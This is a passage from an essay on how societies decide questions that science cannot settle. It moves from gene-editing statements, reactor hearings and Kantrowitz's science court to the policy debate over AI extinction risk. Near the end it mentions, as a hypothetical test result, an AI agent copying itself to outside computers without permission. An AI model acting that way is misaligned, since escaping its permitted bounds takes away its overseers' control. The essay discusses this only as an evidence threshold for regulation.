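Joint statements can also set standards for behaviour. The biologists David Baltimore and Robin Lovell-Badge describe an example in a chapter of *Realizing the Promise and Minimizing the Perils of AI for Science* (Jamieson, Kearney and Mazza, 2025). In December 2015, the organisers of an international meeting on human gene editing declared that it would be irresponsible to make inheritable changes in patients until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and society broadly agreed that the particular use was appropriate.

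In November 2018, on the eve of the second meeting, the organisers learned that the Chinese researcher He Jiankui had edited embryos that had since become twin girls. The statement had not stopped him, but it gave the organisers published criteria for judging him, and Baltimore condemned the experiment as irresponsible as soon as He Jiankui had presented it. The organisers revised the statement that year and again in 2023, when they still found inheritable editing unacceptable. Baltimore and Lovell-Badge know of no further attempts but hesitate to credit the statements for that.

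The gene-editing statements differ from the 2023 sentence on AI in ways other scientists could copy. The organisers gave conditions that would change their minds, said that society had a part in the decision, and promised to return to the question as knowledge and opinion changed. Neither group needed to agree on the probability of a disaster, but the scientists who signed the sentence on AI could have said what evidence would make the danger a higher or lower priority.

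## Who should decide when science cannot answer?

Even when scientists say which of their statements are guesses, officials must still decide what to do. Weinberg thought that societies already had two ways to make such decisions, ordinary politics and formal hearings, and that engineers could sometimes make a decision easier by reducing the danger.

### Politics, hearings and engineering

Weinberg left questions of value to politics, which he described as the way a society shares out resources when it has no market or agreed standard for doing so. In his account, people who want a supersonic airliner use whatever power they have, such as votes, favours and threats to withdraw support, and opponents resist. Experts on science policy can't replace this contest, but they can tell both sides what each choice would cost and what the alternatives are.

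For questions of fact that science cannot settle, he preferred an adversary procedure, a formal hearing in which opposing sides argue and question each other before a board with power to decide. He expected the arguments there to be more factual than in politics, because the parties meet face to face and know the board will ask them specific questions.

He wanted scientists to answer every question they could before a hearing took up the rest. A lawyer can test whether a witness is honest, but in science it matters more whether the witness is competent, and a lawyer's questions don't reliably show that. Where the evidence runs out, honesty matters at least as much as competence, because somebody has to make the expert admit that an answer is only an opinion.

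Engineers can help by reducing the possible harm. They cut reactor emissions to a hundredth of the old limit. If harm is proportional to dose, this narrowed the range in dispute between Gofman and Tamplin and their critics from 0–32,000 deaths a year to 0–320.

Weinberg also thought the harm could be reduced after exposure. H. I. Adler, a colleague at Oak Ridge, had suggested that people would worry less about small, unavoidable doses if doctors could immunise them against cancer. Doctors still have no general immunisation against cancer.

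This remedy works only if engineers know which changes make a system safer and can check that they have made them. Inspectors can measure what a reactor releases. A company can cut an AI agent off from the internet and confirm that it has done so, which limits the harm the agent can do online. But no one can measure whether one AI system's aims are a hundred times safer than another's.

### Containment and public access

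Weinberg supported public access to technical debates partly because the Soviet Union had built reactors without containment. Soviet engineers doubted that a serious accident could happen and thought a containment shell would fail in a severe one. In the United States, outsiders could challenge such claims, and Weinberg gave them some of the credit for the greater emphasis on safety there.

He was cautious about the comparison. The United States also had an influential expert body, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safety, which alone might explain the difference. By 1972 Soviet engineers had started to build containment shells, and he could not tell whether the American debate had influenced them. The timing also weakens the comparison, because American power reactors had containment from the late 1950s, before citizens' groups regularly took part in licensing. The comparison is therefore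 better evidence for independent criticism than for public hearings specifically. The Three Mile Island accident later supported the American engineers' view that containment was valuable.

Weinberg had other fears about public access besides rushed decisions. Designers had added so many safety systems to American reactors that these almost dominated the technology. He also wondered where public involvement would stop. If citizens could debate the details of a reactor, they might also claim a say in whether nuclear or high-energy physics should get more money, or whether biologists could do experiments that might lead to human cloning.

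He still concluded that scientists had no choice but to let the public into the debate. They depend on public money, so a public that felt shut out could do more damage by withdrawing its support than by interfering. He also thought that people affected by a danger have a right to be heard, and cited the saying that someone whose shoe pinches can tell the shoemaker something. In a democracy, he wrote, the public's right of access is "as great as the public demands it to be".

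Even when everyone has a right to take part in a decision, some people's opinions on the facts are better than others'. In the saying about the shoe, the wearer knows that the shoe hurts and whether the pain is worth bearing, but may not know what is wrong with the stitching.

### Reactor licensing hearings

Before a company could build a reactor in the United States, a licensing board had to find "reasonable assurance" that the plant would not endanger the public. The company had to supply that assurance, and opponents could join the hearing as interveners and question the company's witnesses. By then the staff of the Atomic Energy Commission had spent a long time examining the design.

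Harold Green, a law professor, thought the contest was unequal because the public's representatives usually knew less than the company's and, he said, the commission's staff sided with the company at the hearing. Weinberg replied that many companies found the staff's reviews slow and frustrating. Both could be right, since officials who have been hard on a company in private may defend its design in public once they have approved it.

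The commission's long hearing on emergency cooling in 1972 and 1973 tested Weinberg's hopes and fears. Under cross-examination, some of the government's own experts revealed doubts about the calculations behind the rules. The commission then tightened the rules. The public learned how uncertain the experts were, as Weinberg had hoped, but the hearing could not establish how hot the fuel would get. Engineers learned more about that from the 1978 reactor test in Idaho.

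### Kantrowitz's science court

Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist at the Avco Everett Research Laboratory, wanted to hold hearings on the scientific facts themselves. Jurs (2010), in *Science Court*, traces the idea to an article of 1967. Kantrowitz distrusted the usual committees of scientific advisers because members often had preconceived ideas and did not have to answer to the public. In 1976 he chaired a task force for President Ford's administration, which proposed a procedure along these lines:

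1. Officials choose a pending decision that depends on disputed facts.
2. An advocate for each side lists the factual statements on which that side relies.
3. The opposing advocate accepts or challenges each statement.
4. The advocates argue about the challenged statements and cross-examine each other before a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields.
5. The judges publish the accepted statements, their findings on the challenged ones, and a list of points on which nobody has enough evidence for a finding.

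Kantrowitz (1977), in *Science Court Experiment*, wrote that a science court would determine the state of scientific fact when officials need it for a controversial decision. Its judges might find, for example, that a certain dose of radiation would cause a certain number of cancers, but they would not say whether that number was acceptable. *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect*, a literature review, adds that the judges' report would have no legal standing.

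Kantrowitz wanted to use an adversary procedure for the questions that Weinberg would have left to the ordinary methods of science. He chose scientists as judges, which partly answers Weinberg's objection that lawyers can't assess competence. He also had in mind decisions that officials must make before scientists reach a consensus, when the ordinary methods are too slow.

Mazur (1993), in *The Science Court*, recalls that about 250 people came to a meeting on the proposal in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976. The anthropologist Margaret Mead, who arrived as its most famous critic, ended up endorsing a trial. By January 1977 the leaders of the main American scientific societies supported an experiment. Jimmy Carter then replaced Ford as president. He had endorsed the general idea, but his administration did not pursue it.

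Jurs describes several objections to the science court. The physicist Barry Casper argued that choosing which facts to examine requires a value judgement. Richard Talbott thought that anyone competent to judge a dispute would probably already have firm views on it. Other critics said that advocates try to win rather than to find the truth, and that people would treat the court's findings as final and stop listening to dissenters. The name "science court" made this last fear worse. According to Mazur, it reminded people of Galileo's trial, and a journalist had popularised it, while Kantrowitz preferred "Institution for Scientific Judgment".

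A more modest proposal in a Cato Institute article would have kept the existing agency hearings but let experts, not lawyers, cross-examine other experts on the main technical questions.

### The power line in Minnesota

Minnesota came closest to holding a science court on a major public dispute. Physics Today's *US and Japan discuss joint fusion projects*, a set of news reports from 1978, explains how the attempt failed. Two electricity companies wanted to build a 172-mile high-voltage line across western Minnesota. Federal agencies would not let the line follow highways because it would be unsightly, and state agencies ruled out wildlife areas, so the companies chose a route across farmland.

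Governor Rudy Perpich's staff divided the farmers' complaints into compensation, legal procedure, and health and safety. They thought existing institutions could deal with the first two, and in March 1977 Perpich proposed a science court for the third. The companies agreed to this scope. The farmers wanted the court to consider also whether anyone needed the line and whether it could go elsewhere, and wanted the governor, rather than a panel of scientists, to judge. Perpich refused, and the court never met.

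Casper and the political scientist Paul Wellstone interviewed the protesters and found that they mainly objected to losing their land without their consent for a purpose they doubted. They had talked so much about health partly because official procedures, such as environmental impact statements, gave them an opportunity to raise it. This supports Casper's objection, since even a perfectly fair finding on health would not have addressed the main dispute.

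MinnPost's *In the 1970s, some Minnesota farmers were very upset about a plan* (2020) reports that a state council instead held public hearings, rejected the claims of harm to health, and let construction proceed. The state's supreme court upheld the decision. Protesters blocked surveyors and damaged equipment, and gunshots injured a guard. The hearings had not persuaded the losing side to accept the decision.

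### Smaller trials

A similar procedure worked better in 1977, when federal officials used it to assess 11 designs for fusion reactors. They chose it because ordinary peer review would have taken too long. Advocates defended each design, critics looked for weaknesses, and a panel rated the physics, the technology and the usefulness of the finished reactor. James Decker, who organised the assessment, told Physics Today that the participants behaved much more like scientists than lawyers, and that some critics came to support a design when its advocates had convincing evidence. Kantrowitz thought the assessment succeeded because the agency could tell everyone to take part, whereas the governor of Minnesota could not. The participants also had fewer disagreements about values, since they all worked on fusion.

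Mazur tried the first steps of the procedure on another dispute about power lines, in New York State. Two scientists who believed the lines' electromagnetic fields were hazardous gave him a list of factual claims. Their opponents complained that the claims were vague and untestable, so the two scientists rewrote them, and the opponents found most of the new version much better. Both groups had testified at the same official hearings but had never discussed their disagreements directly.

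After this and a few other trials at universities, Mazur concluded that experts disagree about fewer facts than they think. The remaining disputes were always ones that existing knowledge could not resolve, usually because nobody had collected suitable data. He therefore decided that a science court needed no judges. A referee could help the two sides list the facts they agreed on and those they still disputed.

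This result is encouraging for Weinberg's distinction because the opponents themselves found where the science ended. But the trials were small, no public decision depended on them, and Mazur had helped design the procedure he was judging.

He also noticed that the side losing the political fight always wanted to take part, while the winning side had to be pushed. The winners had little to gain from a careful examination of the facts, and they might lose. A voluntary procedure is therefore likely to fail in the most important disputes.

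In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the threat of a ban gave scientists a reason to take part in a local review of their research. Molecular biologists had paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, and drafted safety rules at a 1975 meeting in Asilomar, California. The federal government based its own rules on theirs. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* recounts that the mayor of Cambridge held a public hearing on the research on the same evening in June 1976 that officials announced the federal rules. A local review board then met twice a week throughout the autumn, and scientists from Harvard and MIT had to explain their plans to people outside the field. If the board could not agree on rules that satisfied the city council, the city might ban the research completely.

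In February 1977 the council allowed the work to continue under stricter conditions than the federal ones, including a biohazards committee and regular inspections. The board only had to find precautions that residents would accept and laboratories could afford, which it could do without calculating the chance that a dangerous organism would escape. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

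### The legitimacy argument

A city can supervise a few laboratories without much cost to anyone else, but national limits on AI could affect many more people. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* asks what a government owes to the people it restricts. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has four steps:

1. A government that limits people's freedom must be able to justify doing so.
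2. The justification must not depend on a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject.
3. Any particular extinction probability is such a belief, because no one can show where it comes from.
4. Governments should therefore not restrict AI on the strength of an extinction probability.

The second step resembles the philosopher John Rawls's idea of public reason. He thought officials could appeal to scientific conclusions on basic political questions only when those conclusions were not controversial.

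Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a rule against releasing open models, which anyone can download and run. The companies and researchers who depend on these models would bear most of the burden, so they have a particularly strong claim to an explanation. An official who acts on a forecaster's odds owes people a reason, unlike someone who publishes odds on a horse race. Narayanan and Kapoor think less burdensome measures, such as preparing for job losses, need less justification.

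Narayanan and Kapoor add that people interpret the same number very differently. Lina Khan, who then chaired the Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of disaster at only 15 per cent. They would call someone an optimist only if that person's figure was about a thousand times lower. An official who received a forecast of 15 per cent might therefore do nothing or declare an emergency.

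The legitimacy argument explains why they recommend policies that would help at any plausible level of risk, even a negligible one, and why they put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions.

### Two replies

One reply is that allowing development also imposes a risk on people. If a company builds a system that might kill everyone, most of the people at risk never agreed to it. The belief that the risk is negligible is just as controversial as the belief that it is large. Someone who thinks the risk is not negligible could complain that the government has exposed them to danger on grounds they can reasonably reject. If the second step were applied to both sides, it would rule out allowing development as well as restricting it, but a government has to choose some policy.

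Defenders of the argument can answer that restricting people is different from failing to stop a private company. The difference often matters, but governments also have a duty to protect people from one another. For example, they forbid people to store explosives in a block of flats even if no explosion has happened there. But that rule rests on undisputed facts, and a rule based on an extinction probability would not. So the duty to protect people removes the presumption in favour of permission, but does not create one in favour of prohibition.

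The other reply concerns the burden of proof. If nobody can answer a question, whoever has to prove their case will lose. An American company had to show that its planned reactor was safe enough, and a drug company has to show that a new drug is safe and effective. For chemicals already on the market, regulators have usually had to show that they are dangerous. A lack of evidence would therefore delay the release of AI if governments treated it like a new drug, but allow it if they treated AI like an existing chemical.

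A demand for proof of harm therefore favours developers who act before the evidence exists. By the time the evidence arrives, millions of people may rely on the product, and nobody can recall an open model that thousands of people have copied. But a demand for proof of safety can just as easily keep a ban in place once a government has imposed it. Deciding who must prove what requires a value judgement, which science cannot settle, about which mistake would be worse.

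### Policies that suit many estimates

An invented example shows where the advice to choose policies that suit many estimates helps and where it doesn't. Suppose extinction would cost $8,000 trillion, the figure used earlier for the lives of everyone now alive. A rule requiring companies to report accidents costs $1 billion, brings $2 billion in other benefits, and removes a thousandth of the extinction risk. A long pause in AI development costs $5 trillion and removes a fifth of the risk.

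| Extinction probability without the policy | Net benefit of reporting | Net benefit of a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $1 billion | A loss of $5 trillion |
| 1 per cent | $81 billion | $11 trillion |
| 10 per cent | $801 billion | $155 trillion |

Reporting is worthwhile in every row, so people can support it without agreeing on the probability. That does not mean reporting is enough. A government that adopts only policies that help when the risk is negligible is, in effect, acting as if the risk were negligible. It will reject the pause in every row, even though at 1 per cent the pause does over a hundred times as much good as reporting. These figures illustrate Englander's objection that policies should also help if the risk is high.

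A government that pauses whenever the risk might be high makes the opposite choice and loses $5 trillion if the low estimate is right. Narayanan and Kapoor would also dispute the last column, because they expect restrictions to increase the risk. If they are right, the pause would be a mistake in all three cases. A good policy has to be sound across the plausible effects of acting as well as the plausible levels of risk.

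The legitimacy argument is therefore strong against an official who justifies a burdensome restriction with a single number, but weaker against one who explains why several plausible estimates would justify the restriction and then lets a legislature decide. Democracies regularly make expensive decisions about war and public health while reasonable people disagree about the facts.

### Policies that produce evidence

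In July 2025, Narayanan and 19 other researchers in AI, law and public policy proposed that governments use policy to produce evidence faster. Companies would test models before release and say how long outside testers had, who paid them, and whether they could publish unfavourable results. Companies would also disclose more about their safety practices, and governments would collect reports of harm after release. Researchers who look for flaws in good faith would get legal protection, because many companies' terms of service can be read as forbidding attempts to defeat a model's safeguards.

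The group also recommended defences that would be useful even without AI. More secure software would stop attackers whether or not they use AI, and suppliers of biological materials could make it harder for anyone to build a weapon. These defences are close to Weinberg's engineering remedy because they reduce the harm without requiring anyone to settle first how likely an attack is.

These measures are fairly cheap and would help under many different estimates of the risk. They also partly address the complaint about the burden of proof, because companies would have to help produce evidence that only they can collect. But the records could not establish the probability of extinction by 2100, however many there were.

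People can also ask for evidence as a way to delay. The group recalled that tobacco companies used inconclusive studies to hold off regulation. A government could guard against this by announcing in advance which results would lead to which restrictions. For example, it might say that companies must stop releasing a type of agent if independent testers find that the agent can copy itself to outside computers without permission. Mazur's trials suggest that such rules are easier to agree on before either side knows whom the result will hurt.

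### Present arrangements for AI

In the autumn of 2026, legislatures mostly heard from AI experts one at a time. American senators can question a witness such as Kokotajlo, but opposing witnesses do not normally question each other, and few senators know enough to tell where the evidence stops. Hinton briefed members of Congress in private, so the public could not hear the exchange. Letting expert witnesses question each other, as proposed for agency hearings, would be a small change to Senate practice.

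Scientific panels separate evidence from policy more clearly. The United Nations General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and asked it for yearly reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. The International AI Safety Report follows the same principle. Governments with different aims can therefore use the same summary. But a panel can report that experts disagree about losing control of AI without making either side answer the other's questions.

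The White House accord is voluntary, so it depends on companies' cooperation. The Associated Press reported that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it on 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. An auditor can establish whether a company followed its own procedures, which is a question of fact. Deciding whether those procedures are good enough requires a further judgement, and the accord gives no licensing board the power to make it.

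Anthropic also promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Such evaluators could see evidence that a Senate witness or a UN panel can't. How much the public learns will depend on who pays the evaluators, what they may examine, and whether they may publish results the company dislikes.

| Arrangement | What scientists contribute | Are findings separate from judgements? | Can opposing experts question each other? |
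|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor licensing hearing | Evidence about one proposed plant | No | Yes, usually through lawyers |
| Kantrowitz's science court, as planned | Disputed statements of fact | Yes | Yes |
| Legislative hearing on AI | Facts, forecasts and advice | Only if witnesses separate them | Not normally |
| UN scientific panel | A summary of the evidence | Largely, since it does not prescribe policy | No formal cross-examination |
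| White House accord | Audits of company controls | Not necessarily | No |
| Evaluators inside companies | Tests and inspection | Depends on their terms | Not as part of the pledge |

No present arrangement for AI both clearly separates findings from judgements and includes cross-examination. The closest parallel to Mazur's procedure is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate between worried experts and sceptics, but no official had to act on the result.

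A legislature could ask a referee to prepare Mazur's two lists before a hearing on AI, then spend the hearing on the disputed facts and on how much risk to accept. The legislature would probably have to require companies to take part, because companies that are already free to build what they want, like Mazur's winning side, have little to gain from participating.
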